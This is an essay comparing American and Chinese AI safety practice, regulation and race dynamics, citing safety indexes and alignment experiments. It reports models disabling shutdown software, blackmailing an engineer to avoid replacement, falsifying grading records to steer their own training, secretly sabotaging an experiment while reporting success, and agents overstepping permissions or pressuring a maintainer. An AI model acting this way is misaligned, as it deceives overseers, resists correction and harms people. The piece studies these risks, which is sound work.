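The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. But two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, are two grades apart. America's advantage in this index comes mostly from its top three companies. Without them, the American average falls to 0.99, not far above the Chinese one. Mistral came last, although it is based in a democracy and in the European Union, which has stricter AI law than the United States.

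Even those three did badly on existential safety. The reviewers found that none had an explicit strategy for it, and that they outscored the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Meta and xAI received an F, as did every Chinese company. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, where grades rely heavily on tests of how models behave.

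The index favors companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. It sent every company a survey to fill the gaps, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer. Still, openness deserves some credit in itself, because a company that publishes its methods lets other people find the flaws in them. The index also considers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which is more a political position than a precaution.

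Chinese companies do not seem to be catching up. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported promising steps among the lower-ranked companies and noted that Z.ai said it was developing a plan for existential risk. By the following July, Z.ai had slipped from a D to a D-, and DeepSeek from a D to an F. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer will test for and how it will respond if it finds them. The American leaders also went backward in one respect, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or dropping promises to pause.

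### What Chinese rules require

Chinese companies make few voluntary promises partly because their government tells them what to do. According to the institute's summary of Chinese law, companies that offer AI services to the public must register their algorithms, carry out a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of where their training data came from. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of its turnover, suspend its service or revoke its license. China also has many technical standards that are legally optional but hard to ignore, because regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its binding duties.

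On some points, then, Chinese companies are under stricter obligations than American ones. According to the December index, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the binding rules on labeling and incident reporting, along with the voluntary standards, give Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western ones. A year later, the US Congress was still debating a duty to report incidents.

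But these rules mostly address problems other than loss of control. According to the institute, no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI as of mid-2026. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials tend to use it in that sense. Alvin Wang Graylin visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that people close to the regulators told him safety in practice meant security and control of information. Officials mainly want to ensure that models follow the state's content rules and avoid politically sensitive subjects.

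Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and already consider the rules a burden. By this account, they pay fairly little attention to weapons of mass destruction and hardly any to loss of control, though it is difficult to quantify how much of their safety work concerns the latter.

China's official policy documents address AI safety much more fully than its binding rules do. In September 2026 the government published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Arab48 reports that the framework warns of models that acquire permissions or outside resources without authorization, deceive their evaluators and conceal their capabilities, and stresses keeping AI under human control. Many Western alignment researchers would describe the danger in much the same way. After Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI safe at the Shanghai conference,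 one leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, another of the four specialists, that the remarks "could have been written by me." However, SemiAnalysis points out that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

### Chinese research on loss of control

Several Chinese organizations work on AI safety. In February 2025, prominent experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, describing it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government,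 and did not appear to have been set up to test frontier models itself.

Other bodies do run tests, including CAICT, a government research institute. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a program in which companies can register their models for testing in June and July. The institute then awards certificates and publishes the results. Participation is presumably voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can skip it.

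Fangcun AI, a small group in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University, went further. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, it ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 to see whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

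These tests concern control more directly than CAISI's jailbreaks do. Fangcun also took no money, computing resources or private access from DeepSeek, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. But Fangcun could test only the version of the model available to any customer. According to the news report, Chinese groups rarely assess a domestic model's safety controls in public, so one good study is not evidence that many of them do this work.

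### Why Chinese companies do less

The Chinese government is one likely reason that Chinese developers take fewer safety measures. It requires companies to control content before they can launch a product, so they focus on that, and the policy seems to have worked. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. But a government that can make every company label its output and assess its products could also make them test for loss of control. China's rules reflect its leaders' priorities more than the limits of what a dictatorship can do. xAI and Mistral show that companies in democracies can neglect safety too.

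Several Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip controls leave laboratories with too little compute, which makes them more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would let them have more if safety were really its priority. They also want the chips for other reasons, and nothing obliges them to spend extra compute on testing. A shortage may explain why a company runs fewer tests, but not why it would keep the results secret, since publishing them takes almost no compute. Still, if the complaint is even partly right, the chip controls that protect America's lead also make Chinese models somewhat less safe.

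A company that is behind also has less reason to look for dangerous abilities, because its models have fewer of them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo's essay in the Cairo Review, notes that Anthropic had apparently tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 for national security risks and concluded that they posed none. But Chinese companies are much further behind in publishing safety tests than in capability. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether it could copy itself. Chinese models passed GPT-4 long ago, and being about seven months behind in capability can't explain being more than three years behind in publishing tests like these.

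Open release is a better explanation for the poor results on misuse. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* says that nearly every notable Chinese model that year was open. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests. Its developer can't watch for misuse or close a user's account, and nobody can switch off every copy if the model turns out to be dangerous. But openness also has a safety advantage, because outsiders can examine an open model without permission, whereas METR needed OpenAI's consent to investigate its agents.

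The choice to release models openly seems to be mostly commercial. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop, and they said Alibaba kept some of its models closed for business reasons. American companies publish open-weight models too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models in CAISI's comparison. A separate jailbreak figure for gpt-oss would help show how much of the gap comes from openness and how much from nationality, but NIST gives only a combined figure.

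China also has fewer people working on alignment. Most of the early research on misaligned AI came from the West, partly because the West led in AI research generally. Anthropic acknowledges that growing numbers of Chinese researchers are concerned about safety, but it doesn't think their companies' practices have caught up. A smaller research community means fewer people to run tests, criticize companies and advise regulators. But Chinese companies can still use whatever American researchers publish, if they want to and employ people who understand it.

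Nobody can say how much each of these causes contributes, because they occur together. To isolate the effect of government, researchers would want to observe a frontier Chinese company with plenty of compute and closed models, but none exists.

### Would a Chinese lead mean less effort against AI takeover?

Some supporters of an American lead argue that a Chinese lead would mean less effort to prevent *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems seize power from people. Fewer people in China work on the problem, so the leading project would have less expertise to draw on. Because the United States is ahead now, China could probably overtake it only by a small margin. Both countries would then be racing, and neither would feel able to slow down for alignment research. The United States has a better chance of building a long lead, although it might not use that lead for safety.

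The point about a small margin repeats the time argument, which applies to whichever country leads. The current American lead is already narrow, and a Chinese lead might grow after the first year or two.

However, if China took the lead, its government might well have merged the country's AI projects by then, leaving the leading project with no domestic rivals. A Chinese state project two months ahead of the United States could delay for two months, whereas an American company can delay only until its nearest domestic rival catches up, however far ahead of China it is. But the Chinese project might not use that time, and if its leaders dismissed the danger, nobody outside the project could overrule them.

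The point about researchers is stronger, but it describes China in 2026, not a permanent effect of its government. To take the lead, China would almost certainly need much more compute, and once ahead it would no longer be trying to catch up. It would probably keep its best models closed, as Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are already starting to do. Its developers would also be the first to encounter new dangers, instead of reading about them in American reports. Several of the likely reasons for today's gap would therefore be gone. Beijing could still choose to care only about political content, but the September framework suggests that at least some officials are thinking about control.

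The strength of this reply depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Training alignment researchers takes years, and regulators who have spent their careers checking political content can't quickly learn to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers. If the dangerous period begins in 2027 or 2028, China will probably enter it with roughly the researchers and regulators it has now. If it begins in the late 2030s, the grades that companies received in 2026 will be very weak evidence about either country.

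America's safety advantage could also disappear, because it depends on which American company is in front. If xAI overtook Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the United States would lead China by as much as before, but the world's leading developer would have the same F for existential safety as DeepSeek.

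## Which parts of the alignment problem are the same in every country?

American and Chinese companies put different amounts of work into safety, but they make frontier models in much the same way. They train a large neural network on text, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior they want. Anyone who uses this method faces four difficulties. A government can pay for research on them, give researchers more time, and make companies open their models to inspection or disclose what they find, but it can't change how the method behaves by passing a law.

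### Rewards that differ from what people want

Reinforcement learning needs a score for everything a model tries. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers three common ways to produce one: people judge the model's answers, another AI judges them, or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, a computer checks the result. Each score only approximates what the developer wants. People may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and a program can pass all its tests and still not do its job. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

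A little arithmetic shows why high scores can mislead. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus the grader's error, and the two vary independently along bell curves. Then, on average:

quality above average = score above average × Q ÷ (Q + E)

Q is the variance of quality and E is the variance of error. If they are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better than average. The other 1.5 points are error in its favor, and training strengthens whatever produced that error along with the real quality.

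A government could reduce E by paying for better graders. Halving E would raise the real share of the advantage from one-half to two-thirds. But money can't bring E close to zero when the graders don't understand the work, as will be the case when people grade AI more capable than they are. The survey adds that large models can reason about how people evaluate them, so reward hacking is no longer just a collection of isolated bugs. A model that can reason might look for a flaw in its score instead of finding one by trial and error, as a simple system does.

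Governments can also make training rewards worse, and China's content rules may do so. A model rewarded for repeating a claim that its other training data contradict may learn that satisfying the grader matters more than accuracy. It is unclear whether this habit would spread beyond politics. An American developer that rewards answers for pleasing customers runs a similar risk.

### Goals that fit only the training

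A model can learn the wrong goal even from a perfectly accurate score. Suppose a developer trains a robot to find the exit in a thousand buildings, and every exit has a green door. "Go to the exit" and "go to the green door" earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor either goal. The difference appears only when the robot is in a building with a green closet door. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*.

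More money pays for more varied training. The developer can add buildings with red exits and green closets, which rules out this mistake, but the new buildings will share some other feature. Developers also can't rehearse some situations. For example, no developer can safely give a model a thousand real chances to escape human control to train it not to take them.

One experiment may show this kind of failure in current models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a refusal to help with mass surveillance. The graders only had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions, so the right answer was always no. The researchers told them that the developer would use records marked "no" to train future models out of such refusals. Claude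 Opus 4.8 then gave the wrong answer in 74 percent of 90 attempts. When it was told instead that a "yes" would discourage refusals, its error rate on the same records fell to 3 percent.

Anthropic wants Claude to object to some harmful requests, but not to falsify records to protect that objection. In its published principles for Claude, the company also tells the model not to influence its own training without permission. Claude seems to have generalized from its training to object more broadly than Anthropic intended.

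DeepSeek V4 gave the wrong answer 12 percent of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers chose records about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so these figures don't prove that the other companies' models are more honest. But the two Chinese models behaved much more like GPT-5.5 than Claude did, so in this experiment a model's behavior depended heavily on its developer and hardly at all on its country.

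### Models that can recognize a test

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on scientists from many countries, including Andrew Yao and others from China. It found that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly (as summarized in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Such a model could pass every safety test and still misbehave once customers had it.

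Anthropic's researchers measured how awareness of being tested affects Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior. In a well-known scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 did so 0 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of that awareness, the rate rose to about 7 percent, Lynch and colleagues report. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the problem was solved.

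Chance can also hide a rate this low. If a model's true rate is 7 percent, 20 trials will show no blackmail about a quarter of the time (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23). A government can address this by paying for thousands of trials, but more trials don't help if the model recognizes the scenario as a test, because it will probably do so every time.

American and Chinese researchers agree that this is now a practical problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes behavior that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. It calls for tests that still work when a model may be hiding its abilities or its misalignment. In one example from China, Fangcun found that a DeepSeek model often seemed to recognize its tests.

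Access would help testers more than money would. A law could let them see records of how people use models, so that they could build more convincing scenarios, and let them examine models before release. China could probably order its companies to provide this immediately. But neither government could guarantee that a model would mistake a test for real use, and this gets harder to achieve as models improve.

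### Limited understanding of the inside

If researchers could read a model's aims directly, they would depend much less on tests. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is useful, but that reasoning may not match whatever produced the answer. Interpretability researchers therefore study the activity inside the network. In the recent Sonnet 4.5 experiment, they found something that wasn't apparent from the model's behavior. They could suppress one pattern they knew to look for, but this gives no assurance about patterns they haven't identified.

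This kind of work requires the model's weights, so outsiders need the developer's help to do it on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5.5. A government could require companies to give approved researchers supervised access. It could also pay for computing time and train more people. None of this would make the network simpler, and a government couldn't demand a blueprint of its inner workings, because the developer didn't design them.

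### The same experiments on American and Chinese models

In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known comparison of misaligned behavior in different companies' models. The company tested 16 models in fictional scenarios (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In one scenario, the model worked as an agent inside an invented company and could read its emails. The emails showed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The experimenters left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer.

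| Model | Developer's country | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 79% |

In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived" and did not expect anyone to deploy a model that way. It also acknowledged that models doing real work usually have better options than failure or harm. The rates therefore can't be used to predict how often a model would blackmail a real person, but they do show that the behavior was not peculiar to one company's training. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper on AI agents that cover up crimes, notes that the models in Anthropic's experiments acted against their company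 to defend an earlier goal as well as to avoid replacement.

A year later, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage to test a prompting method meant to improve models' ethical reasoning. None of the models tested took the harmful action, whichever company had made them, so the method had no bad behavior to reduce. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. Developers may have fixed the underlying problem, or their models may just have learned to recognize a famous experiment, as the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests. Results from one group of models also don't show that every developer has fixed the problem.

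Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios for summer 2026. In one, an agent doing research at an AI company objects to an experiment its managers have approved. In another, the founder of a failed startup wants help hiding a payment to himself. In a third, the model works at an AI company that is about to publish a misleading safety claim. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another AI classified the results. The table shows one model from each developer.

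| Model (number of runs out of 20) | Secretly interfered with the experiment | Interfered but told the team | Tampered with the startup's records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 (US) | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 (China) | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

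The Chinese models did badly on tampering with records, and Grok 4.3 was about as bad. In those runs the model was obeying a dishonest user, so this was a failure to prevent misuse. Secret interference is more relevant to alignment and control, because the model deceives the people in charge of it. An American model had by far the worst result on that measure, while the two Chinese models interfered secretly once in 40 runs.

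These results are not enough to rank the countries or the companies. The researchers adjusted their scenarios as they searched for failures, and they developed the one about the experiment mostly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have missed weaknesses in other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so the model could behave differently in real use. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, which competes with every other company in the table, though the researchers have published their transcripts. The results do support the conclusion that this kind of failure occurs in models from different countries, because models from all six developers sometimes overrode the people they worked for.

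### When it happened outside the laboratory

In 2026 agents also exceeded their authority in real systems. The best-known cases are the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Lynch and colleagues describe a smaller case that involved no break-in. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

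The OpenAI agent that entered Australian government websites went beyond its permissions, apparently to complete the task it had been given. An agent could easily behave this way if its training more reliably rewarded finishing the job than staying within limits. Training agents to follow a government's wishes would not obviously prevent this, since nobody wanted the agent to break in.

The companies that disclosed these incidents are American, possibly because American companies have the most capable agents and publish more about their tests. The disclosures are therefore weak evidence that Chinese agents are safer, and a DeepSeek model also overstepped its instructions in Fangcun's tests. The American incidents show that building AI in a democracy is not enough to keep it under control.

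### Tegmark's race with no winner

In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay against the entente strategy, Max Tegmark argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it. He therefore calls the race to AGI a "suicide race," in which both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish line, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

He gives several reasons to expect this. He says most of what companies call alignment trains models not to say bad things, when the goal should be models that don't want bad things. He expects the first AGI to combine language models with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. The leading companies also spend far less on control than on making AI more capable. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan.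 He doesn't believe companies that claim to have a secret one, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control.

We can put this in numbers with Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs of 1 for a country's own success and 1 − e for a rival's, where e is enmity. Suppose that whoever builds AGI has the same chance, p, of keeping control of it. Winning is then worth p and losing is worth p(1 − e), so the advantage of winning is:

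p − p(1 − e) = pe

With an enmity of 0.8 and a 90 percent chance of keeping control, winning is worth 0.72 more than losing, so a country has good reason to care who wins. If the chance of keeping control is only 5 percent, the advantage shrinks to 0.04. If it is zero, there is no advantage, however much the two countries detest each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a similar argument in terms of international relations. They write that a country with a decisive lead in superintelligence might put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that the superintelligence might take that place instead if it escaped control.

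So Tegmark's conclusion depends on p being very low, and this is the weakest part of his essay. In 2024 he had little direct evidence about how models behave when their goals conflict with their instructions. He cited research on deceptive AI, but a reader commented below *The Hopium Wars* that only two of the examples in that research were evidence that AI would be deceptive at all. In others, the developers had not tried to prevent deception, or the researchers were testing what a model could do, not what it was inclined to do. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, because they found deception in models whose makers were trying to prevent it. But they involve models that people can still catch and retrain, and we can't tell from them whether p for a much more capable system is 5 percent or 90 percent.

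The same reader thought the real disagreement was about whether loss of control or permanent dictatorship is the greater danger. The two are somewhat linked, because people can use AI to maintain a dictatorship only if they keep control of it. Someone confident that AI will be controlled will naturally worry most about who controls it.

Tegmark instead proposes developing what he calls *tool AI*, AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would set its own safety standards out of self-interest, and companies would have to meet them before they could build or sell a system. He wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose failure rate must stay below 0.0001 percent per hour. Companies couldn't build AGI until somebody could provide such a guarantee, even if that took decades.

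Tegmark's definition of tool AI assumes the answer, because a system qualifies if people can control it, and finding out whether they can is the unsolved problem. This is easy for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but hard for an agent that works alone for hours on somebody's computer, as current agents do. Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable, but with today's knowledge the rule might forbid many products that people already use.

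### A better chance of getting the work done

Supporters of a democratic lead have a good reply to Tegmark, which is that the technical work is more likely to get done if a democracy leads. This doesn't require them to claim that American training methods work differently from Chinese ones, or that alignment is easy. If a democratic leader would be more likely than a Chinese one to keep control of its AI, then even someone with no preference between the two governments has reason to care who leads, because it affects everyone's safety.

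Amodei made a similar claim in September 2026, writing that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing." In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes this and argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI will remain an obedient tool of the state. This is a little unfair, since the quoted sentence does say that Chinese projects will run alignment risks. But "carefully preventing" is harder to defend, because American AI agents repeatedly got into other people's systems that summer.

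Tegmark and supporters of a democratic lead could both be right, because he is comparing a race with no race and they are comparing one leader with another. Suppose a democratic leader has a 10 percent chance of keeping control of superintelligence and a Chinese leader has a 5 percent chance. A democratic lead then doubles the chance of a good outcome but still ends in disaster nine times out of ten. If waiting would raise either country's chance to 50 percent, racing would be a terrible choice for both.

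There is some evidence that the technical work is getting done in the United States. Anthropic has reported substantial progress against the misbehavior in its original blackmail tests and has published some of its methods. Interpretability work on Sonnet 4.5 then usefully showed that such progress can be less complete than it looks. For the grading experiment, Lynch and colleagues found an easy partial remedy, which was to define the labels more strictly. This reduced the share of wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, from 86 percent to 7 percent. In most of the remaining attempts, the model gave no usable label, usually because it openly refused, which the researchers consider acceptable. Opus 4.8 did better, giving the correct label 92 percent of the time.

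But newer models were not consistently better. In the scenario about the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 overrode its managers in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Results from only 20 runs could vary a lot by chance, but Anthropic doesn't seem to be steadily eliminating the problem.

The results also matter for automating alignment research, which several American companies are counting on. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made an alignment experiment ineffective and told the team it had succeeded. In a different experiment, Claude models falsified their grades when they disapproved of how a company would use them. Lynch and colleagues warn that the two failures could combine. If a research agent sabotaged a training run and the AI that reviewed its work shared its objection, the people in charge might never find out. So far the researchers have produced the two failures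 only separately. But a leader that planned to spend its extra time on automated research would first have to solve this problem without relying entirely on AI reviewers.

This evidence supports the view that American companies do valuable alignment research, but it doesn't show that they do it because the United States is ahead of China. Anthropic might have run the same experiments if the two countries had been level, and the blackmail study dates from soon after DeepSeek alarmed American investors by how close it had come to its American rivals.

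### Do published methods help every country?

If safety research spreads freely, who leads matters less. Anyone can read a paper on how to train a model not to commit blackmail. Petri, the tool that Lynch and colleagues used for most of their experiments, is open source, so a company in Hangzhou can run it on its own models as easily as one in San Francisco.

Researchers in both the US and China support sharing more safety research. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in a personal capacity. It argues that sharing many safety research findings serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost," except for sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be large. For example, hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation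 also keeps outsiders from studying it for signs of misalignment.

Published methods don't help every company equally. Methods for monitoring a model or shutting it down are of little use once its weights are public, so they do less for Chinese companies, which release most of their models openly. The contributors say that careful filtering of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove from open models after release. A company can copy interpretability techniques, but it has to repeat the work on its own model, which takes computing time and people with the right skills.

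Being behind is an advantage in one respect, because followers can borrow remedies from the leader, which has nobody to borrow from. If Chinese models are seven months behind and an American company publishes a remedy three months after it first meets a problem, Chinese developers have the remedy about four months before they need it. This is an argument for having a careful developer in front, provided that it publishes what it learns.

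An example with invented numbers shows how much publication could change the case for a lead. Suppose American researchers have a 40 percent chance of finding an adequate control method before anyone builds dangerous AI, Chinese researchers have a 20 percent chance, and the two efforts succeed or fail independently. With full sharing, whichever country leads has a method unless both efforts fail, so its chance of having one is 1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 52 percent.

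| What happens to the methods | Chance that an American leader has and uses one | Chance that a Chinese leader has and uses one |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries keep them secret | 40% | 20% |
| Both publish, and the Chinese leader adopts American methods half the time | 52% | 36% |
| Both publish, and each always adopts the other's | 52% | 52% |

On these assumptions, the world is twice as safe with an American leader if both countries keep their methods secret, but equally safe with either leader if they share everything. If the Americans published their safety research and a Chinese leader ignored half of it, the chance of a safe outcome would still be 36 percent, close to the 40 percent for an American leader under secrecy.

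The main remaining worry for a supporter of an American lead is therefore adoption, which depends more on governments and companies than on science. Chinese developers could ignore a published method because no regulator asks for it or because it would delay a release. American developers ignore methods too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that many recent AI incidents were preventable with methods that already existed.

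## Does trying to stay ahead make AI more dangerous?

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only while its rivals stay behind, and rivals respond to what the leader does. Suppose the United States announces that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, and keeps the best chips from China for that reason. China may conclude that it has to hurry too, in which case the United States will have created the close race it wanted to avoid. Competitors in a close race are under pressure to cut safety work to avoid falling behind, a problem known as *race dynamics*. A government can relieve this pressure among its own companies by imposing the same rules on all of them, but nobody can impose rules on both the United States and China.

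The objection is to pursuing a lead, which a country can have without making it a goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else, and it therefore avoids restricting its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Anthropic's proposals fit only part of that definition. It wants tighter chip controls on China, but its chief executive also wants a law that could block American models.

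### Why a lead might provoke a rival

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises of the case for racing are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for other countries to catch up and could overcome their nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed country that understood this would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence.

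Katzke and Futerman think the United States could pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide its project, but other countries can observe its data centers, power supplies and chips. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

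This is a serious problem for the time argument, because the long lead that gives the leader time to be cautious also gives a rival the most reason to steal the leader's work or attack the leader. The lead won't last if China can steal the weights of American models, and China may consider force if it can't.

The two researchers do not defend their premises, since they only want to show that the case for racing undermines itself. Someone who wants an American lead but doubts that superintelligence would be militarily decisive can reject much of their conclusion. Anthropic, which expects the competition to continue indefinitely, is closer to this position than Aschenbrenner is. But anyone who takes this position also gives up Aschenbrenner's main reason for thinking that a few months matter so much.

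Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let one country dominate the others, that national security depends on which country gets this power, and that a rival is racing or will race. They first argue that racing would be too dangerous even if all four were true, then question the assumptions about dominance and rivals. Dominance might require a large lead. For example, AI at capability level 30 could overwhelm AI at level 15 but not at level 29. If so, a country that gave up a few months for safety would not risk its survival.

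Rendall and colleagues assume less about technology. Governments act on what they fear, so a race could cause a war even if superintelligence turned out to bring no decisive advantage. Their "triple risk" is that the United States could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of its own AI. Their advice depends heavily on the claim that China is not yet racing to superintelligence and that the United States can still avoid provoking it.

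### What racing does to safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing halves the time each generation of models stays at the frontier, safety researchers have half as long to study each one. Racing also makes safety tests less useful. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but this helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may feel that it can't. Research on monitoring AI agents becomes less useful too, since monitoring may show that an agent is acting against its instructions without giving anyone a reason to delay the next one. Laws and public debate also take time, and they need information that competitors have reasons to keep secret.

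President Trump's order against state AI laws is some evidence of this pressure. It cited competition with China, so the pursuit of a lead has weakened at least the political support for safety rules. Anthropic's decision not to pause unless it has a significant lead is less clear evidence, because its closest competitors are American.

Some policies protect a lead without speeding up AI. Better security against theft would do this, and it would also keep dangerous models away from other users. Chip controls slow China directly, although they may antagonize it. Cutting safety rules to speed up American companies is the hardest of the three to defend on safety grounds. If Chinese companies keep up largely by copying, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, so the United States could reach dangerous AI sooner without being any further ahead.

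### Sabotage and preventive attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries can deter one another from seeking superintelligence through what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each country would threaten to disable any project that seemed likely to give another country control over it. A country could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. If every government expected this response, none would have much reason to start such a project.

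This kind of deterrence might give everyone more time, which is the benefit of a lead according to the time argument. But it would make a large lead a liability, because the leading country would be the first target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that it would last. Methods and chips would keep improving even if nobody dared to build the largest data centers, so smaller projects might eventually be able to build superintelligence. Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving only missile strikes. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training superintelligence there.

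Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and a cyberattack might not stop a large project. China and the United States also seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over something that looks like ordinary computing. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing and Washington already dispute its status.

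The risk of attack therefore seems low today, but it could rise just when a careful leader would want to use the lead it had saved. A leader that paused then would have to convince its rivals that it had paused. Otherwise it would lose months of progress and remain a target.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest preparing for whatever course the race takes by making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Such preparations would reduce what a country loses by coming second, which would affect its reasons to race.

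### When fear of losing control changes the choice

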